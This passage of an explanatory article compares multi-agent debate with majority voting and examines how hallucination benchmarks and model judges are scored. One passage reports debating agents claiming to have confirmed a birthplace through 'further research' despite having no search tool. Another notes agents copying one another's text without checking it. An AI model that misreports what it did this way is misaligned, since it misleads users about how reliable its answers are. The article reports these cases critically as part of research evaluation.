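| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

The average combines two different units. When programming is excluded, search lowers the rate from 71% to 31% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on law, and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Without search, larger models made fewer errors, with average rates of 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

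For the research questions, the paper also reports reference failures separately. With search, they fell from 39% of claims to 7% for Opus and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Subtracting these from the total rates leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. With search, that share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking, going from 47% to 46%. GPT-5.2 Thinking may have kept misdescribing real papers partly because many are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

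HalluHard measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. Under the particularly strict instructions for legal questions, a claim also fails if its citation has the wrong year or the source supports it only in part. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* therefore overstates what the test shows when it reports that Opus with search produces "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". The rate also combines contradicted and fabricated claims, so readers can't tell from it which kind a model produces more often.

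The test is lenient in other respects. The program extracts only claims with a citation, so an invented detail without one goes unchecked. Sampling a fixed number of claims from each response stops long answers from dominating the total, but it doesn't solve the problem of lost facts, although Fan and colleagues argue that it reduces the need to measure recall. On average, 30% of five claims drawn at random from the 20-claim draft would be unsupported, compared with 10% of five from the revision, so the revision would still look better.

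The number of errors can also grow while the rate stays steady. When Fan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Opus from low to high on the legal questions, its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But its answers contained more claims, so the number sampled rose from 1,184 to 1,454, and the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three fields with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, which would matter for critique too, since agents also read earlier text that may contain errors. They found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model. Such repetition can explain only part of the increase, and the follow-up questions may have asked for more obscure details. In programming,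 the rate fell, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about papers and artworks that didn't exist than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known item appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess, but too little for the guess to be right. A benchmark that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

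### Checking the judge against people

All these rates depend on a model judge, so researchers check its reliability by having people label a sample of the same claims and comparing the results. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. They agreed on content grounding for 92.5% of the claims. The HalluHard judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9% and SAFE on 81.8%. Reading full pages probably helps, but the gap between the HalluHard judge and SAFE is only about seven claims.

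Raw agreement can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two people each mark 95 of 100 claims as supported and 5 as unsupported, but choose a different 5. They agree on 90 claims, yet never on which claims are bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement is how often two people would agree if they assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Here it is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be very low when labels are unbalanced, even if the raters rarely disagree. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is about 0.89 in this example. The two statistics measure different things,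 and a low kappa is a concern in a study of rare errors even if AC1 is high.

Jang and colleagues report both for their judge. Two of the authors labelled samples without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which system had written each text:

| Type of error | Sample | Raw agreement between people | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction or fabrication | 150 claims | 64% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
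| Conflict with the supplied document | 100 claims | 64% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Self-contradiction | 100 pairs of claims | 72% | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judge agreed with the two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other. Human agreement is the usual standard, but it is a low one here because the annotators labeled 36% of the factual claims differently, so a judge can match it and still be wrong on many claims. For factual claims, the comparison also covers only the judge's first verdict, before it searched the medical passages. It therefore doesn't show how accurately the judge decides, after that search, which of the remaining claims count as fabricated.

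Claims that the reference doesn't mention are especially hard to label. An annotator who knows that a statement is medically sound is tempted to mark it as supported anyway. Jang and colleagues told their annotators to label such claims "not stated". A model judge can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference, and it may make the opposite mistake of marking a claim as refuted because the reference doesn't mention it.

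Statements about absence need their own rule. The claim "the note does not mention hypertension" is supported if the note doesn't mention it, but a judge that looks for a matching sentence will find none and may choose "not stated". The annotators' instructions covered this case explicitly because it was common and easy to interpret in two ways.

Studies also treat missing evidence differently. In HalluHard, a claim counts as a hallucination if the judge can read the cited source and doesn't find the claim there. If the judge can't open the source, it is instructed to record no hallucination, so an invented claim that cites a paywalled page could go uncounted. In the study by Jang and colleagues, even a true claim counts as fabricated if the search finds no passage that confirms it.

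A judge's errors can make the difference between two methods look smaller, even when the judge favours neither. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and misses 10% of unsupported ones. On average, it would flag 34% of claims in the 20-claim draft, where 30% are unsupported, and 18% in the revision, where 10% are unsupported. The measured improvement would be 16 percentage points, when the actual improvement is 20.

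The bigger danger in a test of critique is that the judge's error rate differs between single-model answers and answers produced through critique. Agents that have criticised one another may write more cautiously or in more technical detail, which a judge may find easier or harder to check. A validation sample drawn only from single-model answers wouldn't reveal this difference, so people need to label some answers from each method.

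## What did the first debate experiments measure and find?

Du and colleagues published the first version of their debate paper in May 2023 and a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Nearly all their experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. On its own, this model got 23 out of 100 school-level word problems wrong, so critique had far more errors to correct than it would with a current model.

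### The set-up

In the main experiments, Du and colleagues had three copies of the model debate for two rounds, numbers they chose to save money. Their released code counts the independent answers as the first round, so each copy revised its answer only once and a debate took six model calls. Each copy received the others' reasoning as well as their answers. If the final answers differed, the most common one counted.

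The experiments used six tasks. For arithmetic, the model worked out expressions of the form a + b × c + d − e × f, with random whole numbers below 30. It also answered questions from GSM8K and MMLU, named squares a chess piece could legally move to, and wrote short biographies. In the sixth task, it chose White's 14th move in 300 grandmaster games, and the chess program Stockfish scored the resulting position. The paper gives a sample size of 100 for arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and legal chess moves.

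In the treasure-chest problem from the first section, one agent answered 225, then 560, then 595, the correct total, which the other agent had given from the start. Its last message contains no calculation. As printed in the paper, it repeats word for word what the other agent had written one round earlier, including the phrase "I agree with the second agent". Nothing in the transcript shows that the first agent found its mistake.

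In other transcripts, the agents reached a correct answer that neither had proposed at first, which voting can't do. Asked for 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, one agent answered 269 and the other 369. After reading each other's work, both gave the correct answer, 275.

### The results

Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, with self-correction (one request to check the answer) and with a majority vote. These are the figures from the ICML version, in which the vote was over six answers:

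| Task | Single answer | Self-correction | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Quality of chess move (Stockfish score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | – | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
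| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate had the highest score on every task. Self-correction was less reliable: it helped with chess but lowered the scores on GSM8K and MMLU.

On the five tasks where a vote was possible, voting alone produced 42% to 54% of debate's gain over a single answer. So roughly half of the gain came from having several answers to choose from, and at most the other half came from agents reading each other's answers.

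The scores for debate and for single answers are the same in both versions of the paper, but the voting baseline changed. In the 2023 version, the vote was over only three answers, as *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) notes, although debate produced six. With six votes, the arithmetic baseline rose from 69.0% to 75.0%, which cut debate's lead from 12.8 points to 6.8. The baseline for the quality of chess moves rose from 102.2 to 105.2, and the GSM8K baseline stayed at 81.0%. The 2023 version had no voting baseline for the three tasks that Du and colleagues classed as factual (biographies, MMLU and legal chess moves). The ICML version added one for MMLU and legal chess moves.

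On arithmetic, six votes and six debate responses were also about the same total length. Debate produced 548 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, and voting produced 564. On the quality of chess moves, however, debate produced about 200 tokens and voting only 49, so the debating agents could write out much more reasoning. These counts leave out the text that agents read, which adds to the computation debate requires.

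### How much of the gain could be chance?

A score on 100 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the sample. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.77 and n = 100 this is 4.2 percentage points, which matches the ± value for a single answer on GSM8K. The released code also calculates its ± values as standard errors. To compare two methods, one divides the difference between their scores by the standard error of that difference. For debate and a single answer on MMLU, this gives

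(71.1 − 63.9) / √(4.6² + 4.8²) = 7.2 / 6.6 ≈ 1.1

By convention, researchers start to take a difference seriously at about 2. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these results:

| Task | Gain over single answer | In standard errors | Gain over vote | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 14.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 8.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Quality of chess move | 31.5 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 1.8 |
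| Biographies | 7.8 | 2.5 | – | – |
| MMLU | 7.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Legal chess moves | 15.9 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

Debate's clearest result was on legal chess moves, the only task where it beat voting by more than two standard errors. The true number of standard errors may be lower, because the printed ± values for this task are too small for 100 positions. They would fit about 300 answers, but if the team counted several answers to each position, those answers were not independent. With 100 independent positions, debate's gain over a single answer would be about 2.4 standard errors. The ± value for debate on arithmetic is also too small, and correcting it would reduce the gain on that task to about 2.4 standard errors as well.

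In another respect the calculation may be too pessimistic, because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, when every method answered the same ones. A paired analysis would use only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. The MMLU scores fit 62 right answers out of 97 for the single agent and 69 out of 97 for debate, so three questions probably went ungraded. If debate corrected seven errors and made no right answers wrong, chance would produce a gap that large about 1.6% of the time. If it corrected 20 errors and made 13 right answers wrong, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 30% of the time. The published tables give only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

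In the ICML version, Du and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on two more sets of problems. If the three sets don't overlap and contain 100 problems each, debate solved 250 of the 300 problems, voting solved 233, and a single agent solved 221. Debate's lead is then about 2.9 standard errors over a single agent and about 1.8 over voting.

They also tried two other models. With GPT-4, debate scored 88% on MMLU, compared with 84% for voting and 82% for a single answer. On the competition problems in MATH, it scored 56%, compared with 45% for voting and 47% for a single answer. With Llama 2 7B, a small open model, debate beat voting by two to five points. In the ICML version, debate outscored voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered different tasks, models and samples and included a further test with larger groups. That consistency is more persuasive than any single comparison, though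 many of the 15 share the same questions or the same model, and all come from the team that invented the method.

Other groups have not found the same advantage over voting. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports that debate did clearly worse than a vote over the same number of answers from the same version of ChatGPT. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that debate matched voting or did worse across 23 open models.

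### What the biography score measures

Of the six tasks, writing biographies comes closest to testing what most people mean by hallucination. Du and colleagues collected reference facts from Wikipedia about 524 well-known computer scientists and asked the model for a bullet-point biography of each. Their released script, which they call preliminary, generates biographies for only 40 of them, so the published score may be based on far fewer than 524 people.

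The grader was ChatGPT again. For each reference fact, it read the whole biography and said whether the two were consistent, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The code discards the uncertain verdicts, so

score = yes / (yes + no)

One of the paper's examples is a biography of Darrell Long that gives him a doctorate from the University of Maryland. According to the reference, he received it from the University of California, San Diego, so the grader marked that fact as false. The biography also says he was chief scientist at a company called Panasas. If no reference fact mentions Panasas, that claim doesn't affect the score, whether true or invented.

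FActScore works in the opposite direction, starting from the text and checking each claim against the reference. In the 2023 version of their paper, Du and colleagues acknowledged that their measure misses invented facts that the reference doesn't mention. The gain from 66.0% to 73.8% is therefore evidence that debate reduced contradicted claims, but not evidence about whether it reduced invented ones.

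The score also doesn't reliably penalise omissions. Suppose the reference for one person contains ten facts, and a biography agrees with six, contradicts three and omits the tenth. It scores 6/9, or 67%. A revision then deletes the three false statements and adds four invented awards that the reference doesn't cover. It still agrees with six facts and now contradicts none, so it scores 100% if the grader answers "uncertain" for the four awards.

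This matters because, according to Du and colleagues, agents tended to disagree about facts the model was uncertain about, and to leave those facts out as the debate went on. The token counts suggest they may have left out a good deal. A single biography averaged about 220 tokens, and a complete debate, with three first drafts and three revisions, averaged 967. If the first drafts were as long as the single biographies, the revisions averaged only about 100 tokens each. Part of the difference may come from people the model didn't recognise, since the released script is meant to skip the debate when an agent writes only one line. Still, some of the 7.8-point gain may come from shortening the biographies rather than correcting them.

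Agents didn't always drop false claims, either. In the paper's example about the computer scientist David S. Johnson, one agent's first draft credited him with the 2013 Turing Award, which he never won. The other agent's draft didn't mention it. After reading that draft, the first agent added the Knuth Prize, which Johnson did win, but kept the Turing Award. Whether the false award affected the score would depend on what the reference says about his prizes.

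To test the grader, the team checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 93. In six of the seven errors, the grader marked a fact as inconsistent because the biography left out part of it. In the seventh, it accepted a biography that described a dead person as still working. The grader usually answered its question correctly, but that doesn't make the question a better test for invented facts.

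The number of "uncertain" verdicts also depends on the grader. *Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs* (pod123, 2024), a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes an informal attempt to repeat the biography experiment with newer OpenAI models. Different graders gave very different scores to the same kind of text, mainly because some chose "uncertain" far more often than others. A version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient grader until pod123 added a sentence telling it to answer "uncertain" if the fact neither supported nor refuted the biography. It then used that verdict more often than any other grader. The debating agents mostly copied each other's biographies.

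The standard errors for biographies are probably too small as well. The released code treats every verdict as independent, but it grades all three agents' final biographies against the same reference facts. Those biographies are often similar after a debate, so three verdicts on the same fact provide little more information than one.

The biography experiment had no voting baseline, so it also can't show whether the agents needed to read one another's drafts or whether keeping only the facts that several drafts agreed on would have worked just as well. The experiment didn't test whether the agents could tell true claims from false ones, which Cohen and colleagues measured with cross-examination.

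### More agents, more rounds and "stubborn" prompts

On arithmetic, accuracy rose steadily as Du and colleagues added agents or rounds. For the ICML version they also ran a larger test, in which ten agents debated for two rounds, producing 20 answers, and a vote used 50. The table sets those results beside the ones from the main experiments:

| Task | Vote over 6 | Vote over 50 | Debate, 3 agents | Debate, 10 agents |
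|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.0% | 92.0% | 81.8% | 96.0% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 67.0% | 67.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |

More answers helped a great deal on arithmetic but made no difference on MMLU, whether or not the agents communicated. This is probably because arithmetic slips vary between attempts, while copies of one model share many factual errors. Arithmetic results are therefore a poor guide to how much extra agents would reduce factual hallucination.

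The ten-agent debates scored four points higher than the 50-answer votes on each task, with fewer than half as many answers. Each gap is less than 1.5 standard errors. The debates did not necessarily use less compute than the votes, because each agent read nine other responses before revising its own.

The wording of the prompt affected how quickly agents agreed. A short prompt asked for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", while a longer one described those opinions as "additional advice". The longer prompt made agents more "stubborn", in the 2023 version's wording. After three rounds on GSM8K, Du and colleagues measured 92.3% agreement with the longer prompt and 96.1% with the short one. The more stubborn agents took longer to agree but reached better final answers. Having ChatGPT paraphrase the prompts changed accuracy by about two points at most, so the results didn't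 depend on one exact wording.

Agents also did better when they saw each other's reasoning. When the program passed on only the final answers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic, from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU. The 63.0% is slightly below the score for a single answer. This is some of the paper's better evidence that agents used the content of the explanations, although the MMLU difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. It doesn't show that agents checked the explanations, since a detailed argument can also persuade an agent that hasn't verified it.

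Du and colleagues tested a more adversarial debate procedure, developed by Liang and co-workers. It scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, well below the scores for a single answer on all three. Du and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, so these figures need independent confirmation, but they suggest that results for one form of debate may not apply to another.

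Two smaller experiments varied the agents themselves. Telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, a gain of about three questions. In a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems, the pair solved 17, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In an example, one agent said the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain and another said Cuba. After one exchange, both gave the correct answer, Cuba, and each wrote that it had confirmed this through "further research". Neither had a search tool, so their agreement came entirely from reading each other's answers. According to the example's caption, the fact on which agents converge "is not necessarily correct".

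In the limitations section of the 2023 version, Du and colleagues acknowledged that agents could settle on a wrong answer and still confidently affirm that it was right. The same section of the ICML version covers only the extra computation that debate requires and the difficulty models had with long transcripts, though an appendix still notes that answers sometimes converged on an incorrect value.

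That appendix also reports how often the agents agreed at the end of a debate: 89.3% on arithmetic, 88.6% on GSM8K, 89.2% on MMLU and 96.0% on legal chess moves. Agreement was most common on chess moves, the task with the lowest accuracy (45.2%). If these figures are the share of debates that ended unanimously, all three agents gave the same wrong answer in at least 18% of the MMLU debates and at least half of the chess debates.

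## Does debate beat sampling several answers and voting?

Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, counting their initial independent answers as the first round. The fair comparison is therefore not with a single answer but with self-consistency, which takes a vote over nine independent answers. Du and colleagues reported that debate did slightly better than this kind of voting. Most later comparisons have found that debate does no better, or does worse.

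### What voting does on its own

Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and there is only one possible wrong answer. In a vote among three answers, the right one wins if at least two of the three are right:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With nine answers, at least five have to be right. Voting helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong:

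| Chance that one answer is right | Vote over three | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |

Wrong answers often differ, which splits the votes against the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong answers have 20% each, a vote over three samples is right 44.8% of the time, with ties broken at random. A large enough vote will pick the right answer if it is the model's most likely answer, even if its probability is well below half.

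A model that scores 60% on a test could have a 60% chance of getting each question right, or it could be right every time on 60 questions out of 100 and wrong every time on the other 40. In the second case, voting changes nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, so their gains from voting level off early. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), a Grok model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 59.0% with three samples, 61.0% with six and 60.3% with nine.

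Matching the number of answers also doesn't match the cost, because debaters read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes (the rest are the prompt). The formula assumes that agents read only the other agents' latest answers. For three agents and three rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as k = 9 + 12r independent samples. If r is 0.8, k is 18.6, so comparing the debate with a nine-answer vote favors debate.

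### A matched test on 23 models

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on the kinds of task Du and colleagues had used. They chose small models because these still make enough errors for critique to correct. They ran every method on the same 100 questions in each test. CommonsenseQA, the one test new to this comparison, has five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

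| Test | One agent | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by three to seven points, except on arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%. But voting over nine independent answers did as well as debate on three of the tests and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA.

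On MMLU, debate beat voting for 12 of the 23 models, lost for seven and tied for four. Its average score was slightly lower mainly because one model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 59% with debate and 69% with voting. With only 100 questions per model, most of the differences for individual models are too small to interpret.

The comparison with one agent is less reliable because the lone agent was told in later prompts to double-check its answer, a form of self-correction, which can lower accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% on MMLU this way, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and 49% with debate. Cases like this exaggerate debate's average gain over a single answer.

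Debate and voting generated almost the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents kept rereading the transcript. Voting could have sampled about 31 independent answers with the same number of tokens. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In ten teams that each combined three different models, a vote on the independent answers scored 84.6% on average across the four tests. After one exchange the score was 87.2%, and it stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over the next three rounds.

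Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected one another during debate. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, where a case is one agent working on one problem. The average agent therefore became more accurate, but voting on the same number of answers raised accuracy at least as much.

### Two technical faults that changed the result

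In this comparison, empty answers nearly made debate falsely appear worse than voting. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a debate transcript grows every round. Five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the transcript left no room for a reply, so they returned empty answers, which the grader marked as wrong. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated GSM8K problems, nearly all the answers in the final round were empty.

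Initially, debate trailed a vote with the same temperature settings by 1.84 points across 276 comparisons. (Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between samples.) After Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

A different software fault favoured debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. It limited eight of the models to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning instead of about 41,000. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, whereas debaters in later rounds could start from the other agents' conclusions. Under this limit, debate led by 3.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the correct limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting scored 54.9%.

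The MMLU-Pro results, where voting led by two points, may still contain errors of this kind. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% with voting and only 53% with debate. Two related models scored much lower with voting than with a single agent, which is also suspicious.

### Mixed teams and personas

If copies of one model share too many errors, a team of different models might benefit more from debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. A repeat with different questions gave almost the same gap.

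In 19 cases, debate between mixed teams of weak or middling models beat the best member's score by at least ten points. But even in these cases, which were selected because debate had done well, voting gained an average of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. The improvement came from pooling different models' answers, which doesn't require the models to communicate.

The two exceptions were a 0.44-point win for debate in teams of three strong models and a 2.8-point win on MMLU in debates between five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice. The second result comes from one of 20 comparisons across team types and tests. Six of these had a clear winner, and voting won five of them, so debate's one clear win needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

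Giving each agent a persona made debate less accurate. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without personas. More varied personas reduced accuracy less. The characters were deliberately strange, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the result doesn't contradict the small gain that Du and colleagues found with ordinary professional roles.

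### The biography result

For biographies, the nine-answer control did not use voting, because biographies rarely match word for word. Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from nine independent biographies of each person and measured the precision of the whole collection. They scored debate in the same way, using the three agents' final biographies. Claim precision was 54.6% for one agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for the nine-answer control.

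Pooling nine drafts gives a steadier estimate of a model's usual precision, but it doesn't make the average claim more accurate. If each draft is 60% precise, the pool is 60% precise too. A user would still receive one of the drafts unless a further step combined them.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute two points of the ten-point lead over one agent to varied temperature settings and eight to the larger number of drafts, partly because eight models happened to write an untypical biography when they worked alone. They consider the nine-point lead over debate more robust. It suggests that agents wrote less accurate biographies after reading other agents' drafts than they did independently, but it doesn't show that voting removes false claims, since no step in the control rejected any.

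The measure is also precision among verifiable claims, which leaves out most of what the models wrote. Google's Gemma 3 27B, one of three model judges, labelled 18.4% of all claims as supported, and its precision was 65.2%, so it must have labelled about 72% as unverifiable. The two OpenAI judges each labelled more than 80% as unverifiable. Many of these claims may be true, since the reference articles were short, but any invented details among them didn't affect the score.

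Refusals also complicate the scores. LFM2.5-1.2B, one of the smallest models, had the highest precision partly because it refused to write about unfamiliar people. Ferreira and colleagues also measured how many of the reference facts appeared in the biographies, which could show whether debate left out true information, but they published this figure only by judge, not by method. It was about 40% with Gemma as judge and about 10% with the OpenAI judges, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

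### Why an exchange may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why debate fails to beat voting. Its experiments used five agents on seven tests. The vote counted the debaters' first answers, so it always used less computation than the debate that followed.

| Model | One agent | Vote over five | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
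| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best form of debate scored 76%. Voting and debate were level on the other six tests taken together. Llama's debates trailed voting more widely.

In the mathematical model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the chance that it chooses an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. All the agents start with the same weights. After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

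Let S be the total weight and p the share on the right answer, so the right answer's weight is pS. If there are N agents, each is right with probability p, and on average Np of them give the right answer. An agent's expected belief in the right answer after the exchange is

(pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

If five agents start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average three of the five will answer correctly, which raises the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves the belief at 60%. If four are right, it rises to 10/15, or 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or 53%. Over many questions the rises and falls cancel out. The belief is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value.

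This result is about each agent's belief, but a vote's accuracy also depends on how the agents' errors are related. Agents that have read the same five answers are more likely to make the same mistake. In the example, one exchange of answers leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged but lowers the accuracy of a vote among the five agents from 68.3% to 67.5%.

Real debates break these assumptions. Agents read each other's arguments, and a sound argument may be more persuasive than a faulty one. In one of Du and colleagues' debates, two agents that started with wrong answers both reached the right one. In the mathematical model, seeing two wrong answers would have made the right one less likely. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, agents switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, so their average accuracy rose, which a martingale doesn't allow.

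Other debates did worse than the model predicts. In the arithmetic test by Choi and colleagues, a single Qwen agent averaged 81.4% accuracy, but five of them scored 67% after three exchanges. The agents must have moved towards wrong answers more often than predicted. Teams of different models also break the assumption that all agents start with the same beliefs.

The equation is therefore a useful baseline and a poor description of any particular debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a more flexible version. If an exchange corrects a share u of wrong answers and spoils a share v of right ones, then accuracy p changes by

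(1 − p)u − pv

which is positive only if p is below u/(u + v). Suppose u is 30% and v is 10%, so the threshold is 75%. A model that is right 60% of the time gains six points from the exchange, and one that is right 90% of the time loses six. A debate can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if agents are three times as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. The flip rates in a real debate will also depend on the question and on how many agents already agree.

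If all the agents receive the same prompt, their messages can't contain any evidence about the answer that wasn't already in that prompt or in the model. Discussion may still help a model with limited time make better use of what it has, but so can more samples or longer reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyzes this trade-off by assuming each agent has a fixed token budget. An agent in a group of n then uses (n − 1)m tokens to read the others' messages instead of reasoning, where m is the length of each message. In that theory, voting does at least as well as debate unless the messages raise the accuracy the model could reach with unlimited reasoning.

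### Studies that disagree

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the first independent check, found that debate did worse than voting over the same number of answers and only slightly better than voting over three. The paper suggested describing debate as a way to make answers consistent rather than as critique.

*Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and co-workers, 2023) compared several debate systems under many settings. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, debate systems beat the sampling baseline in only 21% of that study's comparisons, and in 19% of those in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and co-workers, 2025). In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.0% on MMLU with voting and 53.4% with Du and colleagues' form of debate. On GSM8K, it scored 79.5% and 63.9%, respectively.

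Li and colleagues got a more favourable result for debate in their tests of five models on seven sets of text questions. Debate used three agents and two rounds, so it produced six answers, and the vote used five:

| Model | Vote over five | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| InternLM3-8B | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 68.7% |

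Each of debate's four leads is about one standard error or less, and debate had an extra answer and more text to process. On individual tests, debate beat voting for all five models on MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but lost for all five on the difficult science questions in GPQA. This is some evidence that debate can help with factual exam questions, although it had no such advantage on MMLU in the experiment on 23 models.

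The form of debate mattered more than the choice between debate and voting. Adversarial debate, in which one agent has to argue against the other, scored lower on average than a single direct answer for every model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 38.2% and the direct answer scored 51.0%.

Li et al. and Zhang et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro and got almost the same score for voting, 47.6% and 47.5%. But debate scored 53.2% in one study and 36.6% in the other. Both studies used Du et al.'s debate procedure, so the gap of nearly 17 points probably comes from the prompts, the settings or the way the graders extracted answers. Such details can evidently change scores by much more than the two or three points that separate debate from voting in most studies.

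The strongest evidence for debate at equal computing time comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated how long each method would take on a graphics processor, including the time to move the model's parameters in and out of memory. A single answer scored 64.3%. When each method was limited to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer, the best vote used ten samples and scored 68.7%, while the best debate used four agents and two rounds and scored 70.0%.

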